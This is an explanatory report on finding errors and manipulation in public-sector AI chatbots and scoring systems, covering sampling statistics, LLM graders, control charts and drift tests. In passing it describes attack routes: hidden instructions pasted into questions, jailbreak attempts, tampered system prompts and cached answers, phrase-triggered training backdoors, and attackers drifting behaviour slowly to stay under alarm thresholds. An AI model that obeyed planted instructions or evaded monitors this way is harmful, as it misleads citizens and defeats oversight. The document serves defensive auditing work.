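# Detecting manipulated or erroneous outputs in government AI systems

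## How an AI system that informs the public can go wrong

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer people's questions, draft documents and score cases. A public information system is any system that a public body uses to inform people, or to produce records and scores that it acts on. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, has a chatbot called GOV.UK Chat that answers questions about public services. A drafting tool might turn the recording of a social worker's home visit into a case note, which the social worker then corrects and files. A scoring system might score every benefit claim for its risk of fraud, so that investigators can start with the highest scores. People see the chatbot's answers but may never see the case note or the fraud score.

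Any of these systems can produce a distorted output, which misstates the facts or rules it should convey or withholds what it should give. A distortion is an error if nobody intended it, and a manipulation if somebody inside or outside the public body caused it on purpose. The two can look identical on the screen. A refusal can do as much damage as a false statement if it leads somebody to drop a valid claim.

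More than 7,800 people asked GOV.UK Chat over 15,000 questions between its soft launch in March 2026 and mid-May, with benefits among the most popular subjects, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that some users in the first trial dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

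### One question on its way through a chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a government pays carers a weekly grant and lets them keep it while they earn no more than £200 a week. Until April the limit was £180. In June a woman who looks after her mother asks the government's chatbot whether she will lose her "care grant" if she takes a job at £190 a week. The correct answer is no, but an error at any stage, from her typing the question to the chatbot's reply, can lead to a wrong answer.

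An error can start with the carer's own wording. If "care grant" is also the everyday name for a payment for nursery fees, the chatbot may return the rules for that payment instead. Similarly, in GDS's first trial, most of the false statements followed ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users also try to manipulate the system through what they type. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports 508 attempts in two later pilots at "jailbreaking", which means tricking the system into an inappropriate or harmful response. Usually only the person who attempts a jailbreak sees the result. The carer is at risk if she pastes in a question that somebody else wrote, for instance in a forum post, and it contains a hidden instruction to the chatbot.

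The software next adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the user usually doesn't see. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains that GDS uses its prompt to tell the model to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance. If an official writes in the carers' prompt that the limit applies to household income, when it applies to the carer's own, the error affects every answer on the subject. An official who wants fewer claims could add a line telling the model not to mention that carers may work.

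The next step is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents and passes them to the model as the basis of its answer. *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 transparency record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a pilot in which software split about 100,000 web pages into roughly 700,000 searchable passages. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and picks out the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Whenever an editor publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends a fresh copy to the searchable collection. If one of these updates went missing in April, the carer's answer would be based on the old page and its £180 limit. Someone with an editor's stolen password could get the same result by changing the page itself, and the later steps would still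 work correctly, but on false text.

The language model now writes the answer. A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of earlier writing. GDS instructs its model to ignore those patterns and use only the retrieved guidance, but they can still affect the answer. The model may therefore give a limit of £150 that belongs to another benefit, even when it has been given the right page. Someone can also cause errors deliberately by tampering with the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden association that produces a false answer when a question contains a certain phrase but leaves answers to all other questions sound.

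In GOV.UK Chat, one filter checks the incoming question for patterns such as email addresses and card numbers, and another uses a language model to check the finished answer for unsuitable tone, poor quality and anything that amounts to advice. The carer's question is awkward because it concerns her own job and grant, and the government told the press that the chatbot "is not designed to provide personalised advice", as Think Digital Partners reported. A filter that treats the plain statement of a rule as advice will block a correct answer. Someone inside the public body could also add carers' grants to a list of forbidden topics while the grants are in the news.

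Some services save money by storing answers to common questions and reusing them instead of running the model each time. If nobody cleared out an answer stored in March, the carer would read in June that £190 is too much. An intruder with access to the stored answers could rewrite one, and everyone who asked that question afterwards would receive the altered answer.

Last, the reply has to reach her screen. A faulty display might cut off the final sentence, which says that the limit applies to pay after tax. A counterfeit copy of the app might show her the genuine answer but add a link to a fraudster's application form.

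If the carer reads that she would lose her grant, neither she nor anyone else can tell from the sentence alone where it came from. An outdated page, a bad prompt, a tampered data store and a model error can all produce the same words.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A person who asks an AI system the same question twice may get different replies even if nobody has tampered with the system. A language model builds its text from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The model then uses the text so far, including the new token, to compute the next set of probabilities, so a different pick early on can change the rest of the answer.

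Operators can turn off the random choice of tokens by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Identical questions should then produce identical answers, but often they do not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 1,230 plus 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the additions. The carer's answer can therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

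The rounding usually makes no difference to the text, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Horace He sent an openly available model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After Horace He rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, and on a smaller model, a test run that had taken 26 seconds took 42 even with an improved version.

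These differences between answers, when an unchanged system gets the same question again, are called run-to-run variation. Much of it is harmless, but some is not. If, hypothetically, the chatbot gives the wrong earnings limit one time in ten, about one carer in ten will be misinformed, and a checker who asks only once will probably get the right answer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives this variability as one reason why tests before launch cannot replace measurement afterwards.

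### Odd answers and wrong answers

To notice that a system's behaviour has changed, a checker needs a baseline, which is a record of past or approved behaviour to compare it with. An anomaly is an output, or a pattern of outputs, that departs from the baseline. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a widely used survey, distinguishes three kinds of anomaly, and its credit card examples apply to chatbots with little adjustment.

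A point anomaly is a single item that stands out from the rest, such as one very large purchase on the card of someone who usually spends little. A chatbot answer that gives the carers' earnings limit as £20,000 a week would be another example.

A contextual anomaly is something that would be normal in another context. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a shopper who spends $100 a week except at Christmas, when she spends $1,000. Spending $1,000 in a week in July would be suspicious. Similarly, the reply "applications open in October" is normal in August but strange in December, and a detector that checks the text without the date will miss the anomaly.

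A collective anomaly is a group of items that is abnormal as a whole, although each item looks normal on its own. The survey's example is a heart trace that stays at a common low value for too long. A real case occurred in a commercial service while the US organisation States United was studying how AI platforms answer voters. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, Google AI began returning lists of links instead of written summaries around 2 February 2026, and seemed to do so more for election questions than for others. A single list of links would not look unusual, so the change can be detected only by comparing many replies, sorted by subject.

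All this depends on knowing what is normal, which is hard to establish. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST report asked whether anybody had established baselines, and wanted agreed thresholds for how large a deviation should prompt a review. Normal behaviour also drifts, meaning that a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy change gradually after it goes into use. For example, carers may start asking about a new kind of contract, so that the old guidance fits their questions less and less well. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warns in its guidance on anomaly detection that an attacker may deliberately shift a system's behaviour gradually to stay under the alarm threshold, and that rare but valid cases may set off the alarm.

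An anomaly is not always a distortion. When the earnings limit rises in April, a properly working chatbot changes its answer overnight for every carer who asks about it. The new answers are all correct, even though they differ greatly from the baseline.

A more troubling case is a chatbot that is wrong from the start. Suppose the builders of a second chatbot load the old page by mistake and launch in May. The chatbot wrongly gives the limit as £180 from its first day, so new wrong answers match the baseline and the detector raises no alarm. When an editor corrects the page, the answers change and the detector flags the correct ones. Somebody has to check answers against the rules to find out whether they are true, because comparing them with past answers can only show that something has changed.

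### What a checker can see

Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. The carer has this kind of access, as does any journalist with the app. White-box access is the ability to inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its internal computations. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, data and details of how the operator has set up the system. They point out that a checker with only black-box access cannot study a filter separately from the rest of the system. This seriously limits checks on the carer's chatbot, since a refusal might come from the prompt, the model or the filter. Access can also differ between parts of a system. For example, a public body that rents its model may be able to read its entire prompt but not inspect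 the weights.

An AI system that informs the public can be opaque in three ways. The vendor may keep the model secret, as companies commonly do with the weights of their leading products. The computation may be too complex to interpret, so that even a checker who has all the weights cannot explain why the system answered £180 rather than £200. Or the operator may not disclose the system's settings. For example, the White House's America.gov chatbot stopped answering questions about the 2020 election, and the White House did not say whether it had changed the chatbot's settings, according to Realitatea's *Robotul guvernamental american nu mai răspunde la întrebări despre alegerile din 2020*, a Romanian report based on the news agency AFP.

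This division differs slightly from the best-known one. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) groups corporate and state secrecy together and adds technical illiteracy, meaning that most people cannot read code. Separating vendor secrecy from operator secrecy helps when checking a government system because the remedies differ. A contract or a law can give inspectors access to a vendor's model, while an operator could publish its settings immediately. Only research can make complex models easier to understand, and it may not succeed. Some operators already publish part of their settings. In its record for GOV.UK Chat, DSIT gives the exact model version and describes the filters but does not include the system prompt.

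A checker can look for errors or manipulation in six ways. The most direct is to grade a sample of the system's answers against official sources. Software can monitor the live system's outputs for departures from the baseline. Outsiders can ask the same questions every week and test whether the answers have changed by more than run-to-run variation would explain. Researchers with white-box access can examine the model's internals for traces of falsehood or tampering. The operator's records, if someone can verify them, can show which model, prompt and documents the system used for a particular answer. Complaints, appeals and independent inspections can reveal what happened to the people affected, including when the system was wrong by design.

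## Checking a sample of answers against official sources

The most direct way to find distorted answers is to check a sample of the system's answers. The checker compares each one with a reference answer established from official sources and decides whether the system's answer passes.

This method arguably belongs first because it tests whether an answer is true, so it can catch even a chatbot that has been wrong since its launch, whatever the cause. It requires only black-box access, so a newspaper can use it as well as a ministry can. The result is a percentage, which is simple to publish but easily misread.

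### Questions and reference answers

An operator can take its questions from the system's own logs, but outsiders usually have to make them up, and made-up questions tend to be too tidy. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by American researchers and the Open Data Institute (ODI), a London non-profit, used a language model to generate about 22,000 questions and reference answers from GOV.UK pages. The researchers modelled the wording on online forums, mostly Reddit, because synthetic questions are usually stiffer and fuller of keywords than real ones. A checker who uses only the correct term "carers' grant", for example, would miss an error that appears only when someone types "care grant", such as an answer about nursery fees.

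Many questions have no right answer until the checker specifies some facts about the person. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, gives staff at its walk-in offices a tool that takes them through a series of questions and generates an answer for the taxpayer's situation. A reference answer for the carer also depends on her circumstances, including her weekly pay and the grant she receives, and on the date. Majithia and colleagues concede that changes to GOV.UK will make their reference answers out of date almost as soon as they release them.

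Checkers who copy their reference answers from the government's own web pages may copy errors too. If an intruder changes the earnings limit on a page and the checkers copy it, they will mark the chatbot's false answer correct. Someone who knows the regulations is more likely to notice the error. When the Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) tested AI Answers, a chatbot for the Canadian government's website, staff from the departments concerned marked answers on their own subjects. In doing so, Canada's employment department found that its pages gave outdated instructions for submitting forms.

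Checkers also have to decide what counts as correct. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked GOV.UK Chat whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot told him he would still be eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit, but there is a well-known cliff edge at £100,000. His new salary would be exactly at that limit, so a checker who looked only at the yes or no might pass the answer. A parent who believed the reason could accept the next rise and lose the childcare support. Marking each claim in an answer separately would catch the mistake.

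### How many answers to mark

Suppose the operator of the carers' chatbot picks 500 answers at random from a month's logs and finds that 450 are correct, a score of 90%. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Another 500 answers would probably give a slightly different score. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500), or about 2.6 percentage points, so the true figure for the month plausibly lies between 87.4% and 92.6%. The operator would have to mark four times as many answers to halve the margin.

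Comparing two months requires marking far more answers. A fall from 90% to 87% means 30 more wrong answers in every thousand. Statisticians usually design such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size (its "power") and a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. The number of answers needed each month is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.03², or about 1,770. An operator who marks 500 a month will miss such a fall more often than not.

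Errors on rare subjects are even harder to detect. If 0.2% of all questions concern the carers' earnings limit and the chatbot gets every one of them wrong, a random sample of 500 answers has about a 37% chance (0.998^500) of including none of those errors. The operator would need a sample of about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, a single wrong answer about the limit, among 150 or so unrelated mistakes, is unlikely to alert anyone to a problem with that subject.

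The remedy is to sample by topic. If the operator reserves 20 of the 500 places in the sample for questions about the earnings limit, a chatbot that always gets it wrong will fail all 20. If the chatbot is wrong only one time in ten on this topic, there is still an 88% chance that the 20 answers will include at least one mistake. A purely random sample of 500 would have less than a 10% chance of including a mistake about the earnings limit.

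Reserved places distort the overall score unless the operator weights each topic by its share of real questions. Suppose half of the 20 answers to carers are wrong and 90% of the other 480 are right. A simple average gives 88.4%, but carers ask only 0.2% of the questions, so the weighted score is 89.9%. The chatbot is misleading half the carers who ask about the limit, but this lowers the weighted score by only about a tenth of a point, so an operator who publishes only that score will hide the problem.

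Real errors do cluster. In 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, sent staff posing as taxpayers to the agency's walk-in offices to ask one of three tax questions. They got wrong answers on 28 of the 61 visits where they received full assistance, according to *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026). Twenty of the 28 wrong answers were to the same question, about reclaiming a share of a joint refund that had gone towards a spouse's old tax debt.

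With a limited budget, it makes sense to reserve part of the sample for topics where a wrong answer would do the most harm, where the rules have just changed, or where somebody has a motive to tamper. The earnings limit in April would meet the first two criteria. But this only helps when the checker can guess where to look. If an attacker has planted a backdoor triggered by one odd phrase, the checker's list of topics will almost certainly not include that phrase.

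### The scores that governments report

GOV.UK Chat launched in mid-May 2026, and the press gave its accuracy as 90%. The Government Digital Service (GDS) had published that figure in March after two pilots, up from 76% in its earliest benchmark. Subject experts and automated tools rated the answers, passing only those that met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS said many of the failures were answers that covered only part of the question. The remaining 10% is therefore a mixture of false and incomplete answers, in unknown proportions. GDS could probably separate them, since factual accuracy and factual completeness are two of the six criteria its developers use.

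GDS gave no margin of error for the 90% accuracy score. It reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in the second pilot, and if the score comes from a random sample of that size, the margin is only about 1.6 percentage points. The unanswered questions matter more than this margin. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope, though some of its refusals may have been sensible. If the accuracy score covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

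Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), which announced the launch, reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot, but this time gave no number. In another problematic exchange that week, Neidle asked the chatbot whether he would have to declare and pay tax on two MacBooks he sold on eBay for £1,300. It replied that this depended on whether capital gains tax applied to the profit, which Neidle called "stupid" because MacBooks are not subject to that tax. Nobody can calculate an error rate from his examples, because an expert chose them to find weak spots. They are useful for the same reason as reserved places, and they revealed serious mistakes that are compatible with an average of 90%.

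The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) has also claimed about 90% accuracy for its chatbot, Charlie, but the published evidence is much weaker. Until November 2025 Charlie followed fixed rules, and CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reported that it gave correct information about a third of the time when Canada's auditor general tested it. The test apparently had six questions. Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*, a summary of press coverage, reports that Charlie got two right and other public AI tools got five. A chatbot that was right half the time would get two or fewer out of six about a third of the time, so this result justifies little beyond testing Charlie properly.

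The CRA then replaced the old Charlie with a generative version, which composes its answers as GOV.UK Chat does. According to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), the agency put its accuracy at "approximately 90%" based on tests before release. The Canadian newspaper Western Standard, citing internal records, reported that 90% was also the agency's benchmark. Neither report explains what the testers counted as correct, so we can't compare this 90% with GDS's. The records also showed that Charlie sent people to obsolete tax forms and wrongly told them that they could still change their direct deposit details by phone. In an October report, 63.6% of the users who left feedback described a negative experience, although these users are not a random sample either.

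A score also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The Canada Revenue Agency announced in its notes for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), that the chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000. After a change of that size, the operator has to check a new sample of answers.

The Canadian government has been more forthcoming about AI Answers. The Canada.ca Experience Office reports accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7% for three successive trials, on a page it has updated since 2025. It marked 994 answers in the second trial and 1,155 in the third. For the first, it gives two incompatible sample sizes, 800 questions in one place and 13% of the total in another, which would be about 230. Even with 800, chance could easily produce a rise from 94% to 95%. The rise to 96.7% is right at the usual threshold for ruling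 out chance, and by then the invitations to use the chatbot were on different pages, so the questions had changed too.

The Experience Office also counted "golden" answers, which were fully correct and useful. They made up 66% of answers in the first trial and 80.5% in the second. So in the second trial, one answer in twenty counted as an error, but about one in five was not fully correct and useful. A public body can report 95% or 80.5% for the same chatbot in the same fortnight, depending on which standard it chooses.

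TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) found that the IRS had never assessed the accuracy of its chatbot for people with unpaid tax or missing returns. In March 2025, the auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement because of problems such as broken links and forms without instructions. They also typed 53 terms into its search box, and for 44 of them the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. Some searches returned programming code.

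These numbers measure whether the chatbot was helpful, so they are not error rates like the British and Canadian figures. The IRS chatbot gives preprogrammed responses and uses no generative AI, so a checker could in principle read the answer on every path. Nobody can do that with GOV.UK Chat, because it writes a new answer each time.

### Comparisons with human staff

Ian Murray, the British minister for digital government, called GOV.UK Chat "much more accurate than the human context", according to LBC. He may be right, but GDS's accounts of the pilots and the launch don't include a comparable accuracy score for call-centre staff.

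The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) describes 167 test calls in which auditors asked staff general tax and benefits questions. Staff answered accurately 17% of the time on individual taxes, 54% on business taxes and 56% on benefits. Their answers were complete 31% of the time on business taxes and 33% on benefits.

The CRA disputed the impression this gave. Its *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) put agents' accuracy at 92%, based on more than 100,000 call recordings that the agency reviews each year. Both figures can be true, because the two organisations measured different kinds of call by different standards. About 80% of the CRA's calls concern the caller's own account, where the agent can look up the facts, while the auditors asked general questions. The 17% rests on only 50 calls, but its margin of error, roughly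 ten points, is too small to explain the gap.

The general questions are the fairer comparison for a chatbot that works from public web pages. That comparison would favour Charlie heavily, at 90% against 17%, but there is no sign that the agency marked both on the same questions by the same rules.

Another difficulty with TIGTA's visits to the IRS offices is deciding which ones to count. Its 46% error rate covers the 61 visits where staff gave full assistance. On 19 other visits, an employee near the entrance gave an incomplete or inaccurate reply in a brief exchange, and TIGTA classed these visitors as not assisted. Counting these visits would raise the rate to 59% (47 of 80). TIGTA chose the offices based on where its staff were available, and it warns against applying the results to the whole country.

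### Commercial chatbots on public matters

Many people ask ChatGPT or a rival about benefits or voting instead of using a government chatbot. The error rates of these general chatbots can't be used to estimate those of a chatbot that a public body has restricted to its own guidance. Studies of them are still useful, partly because the researchers explain in more detail than most governments how they marked the answers.

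In the ODI study, Majithia and colleagues tested seven models on 7,355 questions and four OpenAI models on 500, without giving any of the models government pages to read. Press coverage gave the impression that every model had faced more than 22,000 questions, which is the size of the full collection. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

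The researchers split each answer into separate claims and checked every claim against the facts in the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer to the carer's question contains four facts, and a chatbot makes five claims, three of which the reference supports. Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims (3/5, or 0.6), and recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of reference facts (3/4, or 0.75). The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either is low. Here it is 0.67.

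Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The variation within each model was more worrying. OpenAI's o3 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81, because most of its answers were nearly perfect and a minority were very bad. Users can't tell which kind they have received, since no model declined to answer more than 1.4% of questions in the main test. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, wrongly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order.

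A study of election questions also found that accuracy varied between products. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports results from Innovating for the Public Good, an American non-profit that is testing seven chatbots before the 2026 midterm elections. In data from October 2026, 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On these questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

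Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had sent some questions through its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared the interface with the public website and found similar results. An automated script is the cheapest way for outside testers to ask a government chatbot a thousand questions, but it has to reach the same system that the public uses.

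### Letting a language model do the marking

Marking 1,770 answers a month by hand would occupy several experts, so operators increasingly use a second language model. This model receives the question, the reference answer, the chatbot's answer and a set of marking rules, then grades the chatbot's answer. GDS uses one whenever it changes GOV.UK Chat, to check whether the new version does better on questions with known answers. The Canadian team marked 174 of the 1,155 answers in its third trial automatically and the rest by hand.

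Majithia and colleagues automated the whole process. A very small model first removed refusals. Llama 3.1 8B then split the remaining answers into claims and decided whether the reference answer supported each one. The researchers compared 100 outputs from these stages with human judgement. The refusal detector wrongly removed about one valid answer in 150. Llama tended to find two or three more facts in a text than a person did. The researchers reported "strong alignment" with people on the most important decision, whether the reference supports a claim, but gave no figure.

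Even a precise figure for agreement can mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of a chatbot's answers are right and that the grader passes 95% of the right answers and catches 80% of the wrong ones. It then agrees with a human expert 93.5% of the time, but a grader that passed every answer would agree 90% of the time without catching any wrong ones. A public body should therefore ask what share of the wrong answers the grader catches.

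The same grader would put accuracy at 87.5% instead of the true 90%, because it wrongly fails more answers than it wrongly passes. That is easy to correct once people have marked a few hundred of the same answers and measured the shares of good and bad answers that the grader passes, here 0.95 and 0.20. The corrected score is (0.875 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), or 90%. The correction doesn't fix individual verdicts. Out of every 1,000 answers, the grader would still fail 125, including 45 good ones, and pass 20 bad ones that nobody would look at again.

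Errors shared by the grader and the chatbot are more dangerous because they leave no disagreement to investigate. Both models may have learned from the same old web pages. If both learned a carers' limit of £180, the grader may accept that figure even when the reference contradicts it or doesn't cover the point. A model may also prefer writing that resembles its own. Majithia and colleagues warn that this could have affected their results, since Llama 3.1 8B was both the grader and one of the eleven models tested. It came third, ahead of all four OpenAI models, but dropped to eighth when the researchers added three sample answers to the prompts. Favouritism is therefore a possible but unproven explanation for its high ranking.

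The results also suggest that the grader was too lenient. Claude's answers made on average 16.6 more claims than the reference answers, which were only about 500 characters long. To score 0.87, an answer needs support for at least three-quarters of its claims. Such short references seem unlikely to support so many extra claims unless Claude repeated itself or Llama counted unsupported claims as supported.

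Operators can reduce these risks by choosing a grader from a different company and telling it to rely only on the reference answer. *OpenGovCorpus*, an earlier version of the ODI work by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, used openly available models, GPT models and people as graders, which makes it easier to spot verdicts that depend on the grader. People should also re-mark a random share of the answers that the grader has passed. If the chatbot and the grader both put the limit at £180, the carer's answer will pass, and experts who review only the failures won't see it.

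## Watching the live system for unusual outputs

An operator who marks 500 answers a month may not learn until May that the carers' chatbot went wrong in early April. If the chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day, the sample covers fewer than 2% of its answers and can easily miss a rare fault. Software can instead examine every output as the system produces it. It can't mark each answer against official sources, because nobody has written reference answers for today's questions. But it can count refusals, compare this week's answers with last month's and flag unusual answers, often within minutes.

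The best argument for live monitoring is that nobody has to guess where the fault will be. Reserving places in a sample helps only with topics that a checker already suspects, whereas a monitor covers every topic. It can also hold back a suspicious answer before the carer reads it. However, monitoring requires access to the logs, which only the operator, or somebody with the operator's permission, can read. Most monitoring also compares outputs with a baseline, so it finds anomalies, which may not be distortions.

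### Control charts

The simplest monitor tracks one number over time. The engineer Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s to help factory managers distinguish a faulty machine from normal variation in its output.

Suppose, for illustration, that the carers' chatbot gets 1,000 questions a day and usually refuses 4% of them. The daily rate will vary, because some days bring more awkward questions than others. The standard deviation, written σ (sigma), measures this variation, and here it is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.62 percentage points. The chart plots each day's rate against two limits set three standard deviations either side of the usual rate, at about 2.1% and 5.9%. If nothing changes, a point will fall outside three-sigma limits about once in 370 days, a figure that SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* derives from the bell curve.

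The operator will notice a large fault the same day. For example, an update might make the chatbot's filter treat every mention of earnings as a request for advice, raising the refusal rate to 12%. A drop below 2.1% also deserves attention because it could mean a filter has stopped working.

Small faults take longer to detect. Suppose a minor change to the filter permanently raises the refusal rate to 5%, so ten more people a day get no answer. The daily rate will exceed the 5.9% limit on only about one day in ten. The operator will wait nine or ten days for an alarm on average, and occasionally a month. The rate will probably be back inside the limits the day after the alarm, so the operator may be tempted to dismiss it.

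The limits are wider still for a small service. GOV.UK Chat averaged a few hundred questions a day in its first months. At 200 questions a day and the same 4% refusal rate, the upper limit would be about 8.2% and the lower limit would be below zero, so the chart could not detect a fall in refusals.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum finds small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from one day to the next. The operator updates a running total S each day:

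S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ0 − k)

Here x_t is the refusal rate on day t, S_{t−1} is the previous day's total, and μ0 is the usual rate of 4%. The operator subtracts a small allowance, k, each day so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. It is often set to half the shift the operator wants to detect, so here it is half a percentage point. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the total from going negative, so a run of days with low refusal rates can't hide a later fault. The operator raises an alarm when S passes a chosen threshold, such as 2 percentage points.

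Suppose the refusal rate over five days is 5.2%, 4.3%, 5.6%, 4.8% and 5.5%. All five are below the control chart's limit of 5.9%. The operator subtracts 4.5 points from each rate, which gives 0.7, −0.2, 1.1, 0.3 and 1.0, and adds these to a running total. The total is 0.7 on the first day, then 0.5, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.9, which triggers the alarm on the fifth day.

That is fairly typical. While the true rate is 4%, the total tends to lose half a point a day and stays close to zero. Once the true rate is 5%, the total tends to gain half a point a day and passes the threshold after about five days on average. This is roughly half the control chart's delay, without more false alarms. The total detects the change sooner because it combines evidence from several days. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual for statistical software, explains that each point on a Shewhart chart uses a single sample, while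 each point on a cumulative sum chart uses every sample so far.

The control chart is still useful for catching a one-day jump. A rate of 6.2% on a single day crosses the chart's upper limit but raises a cumulative sum from zero to only 1.7. An operator can easily run both, along with a second cumulative sum that detects falls in the rate.

Neither would protect the carer if the fault affected only her topic. Questions about the earnings limit make up 0.2% of the total, or two a day, so if the chatbot starts refusing them all, the overall refusal rate rises by less than 0.2 points. A separate count of refusals for the topic works far better. If the chatbot normally refuses 4% of these questions, three refusals in a row would happen by chance about once in 15,000 times, so the operator could safely raise an alarm on the second day. However, the operator would have to keep hundreds of these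 counts, each with its own false alarms.

A chart also shows only what software can count. If the chatbot starts telling carers that the limit is £180, the refusal rate stays at 4% because the chatbot is still answering their questions.

### Drift tests

Operators can watch for drift by comparing a whole set of inputs or outputs with an earlier set. They sort both sets into the same categories and calculate how far apart the two distributions are. One simple measure is the total variation distance:

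D = ½ × Σ |p_i − q_i|

Here p_i is the share of items in category i during the baseline period, q_i is the share now, and Σ means adding up the differences across all categories, ignoring their signs. Suppose that in March the chatbot gave full answers to 80% of questions, partial answers to 16% and refusals to 4%, and that in one week of June the shares are 74%, 18% and 8%. The differences are 6, 2 and 4 points, and D is half their sum, or 0.06, so 6% of the answers would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other.

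Some distance will appear even if nothing is wrong. To find out how much is normal, the operator can calculate D between many pairs of ordinary weeks and raise an alarm only when a new week's D exceeds nearly all of those values. The Alan Turing Institute warns that anomaly detection needs substantial historical data and may struggle with seasonal patterns, which most public services have. For example, a tax chatbot's outputs in the last week of January will differ from its outputs in November even if it is working correctly.

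It helps to test inputs and outputs separately. If questions about carers' grants triple after a television report, the answers will change too, even though the chatbot may be working perfectly. A change in the answers while the questions stay the same is more suspicious, because the cause probably lies in the system. With little extra effort, the operator can compare outputs against both a fixed baseline and a moving one, such as the previous month. The fixed baseline goes out of date, but the moving one can absorb a slow decline without ever raising an alarm.

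Like the charts, a drift test depends on which categories it uses. An answer that gives a limit of £180 instead of £200 has the same topic, length, tone and number of links as the correct one. The distance stays at its usual level unless the quoted limit is one of the categories, and anyone who thought to include it could check the figure directly.

### Outliers among single outputs

Operators can use charts and drift tests to check many outputs together, but they may also want to find a single bizarre answer among the thousand produced in a day. An isolation forest is a popular method for this. The software describes each answer with a few numbers, such as its length, its number of links and the time it took to write. It then picks one of these features at random, splits the answers at a random value, and keeps splitting each group in the same way until every answer is alone. An answer of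 4,000 words with no links is usually alone after two or three splits, while an ordinary one in a batch of 256 takes about ten. The software repeats this with many random sets of splits and flags the answers that took the fewest splits on average to isolate.

The method also suits scoring systems, whose records are already numerical. If claims with similar rent and wages have fraud scores between 10 and 30, a claim with a score of 98 will stand out. But if the system wrongly gives every carer a score of 98, the carers' claims will sit close together and take many splits to separate, so the method may not flag them.

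Another approach uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and that chatbots use for retrieval. The software measures how far each new answer is from its nearest neighbours among past answers on the subject. If the chatbot replies to the carer with a football report, or with abuse that somebody tricked it into producing, the answer will be a long way from anything in the archive. (With white-box access, a checker can look for outliers in the model's internal activity as well.)

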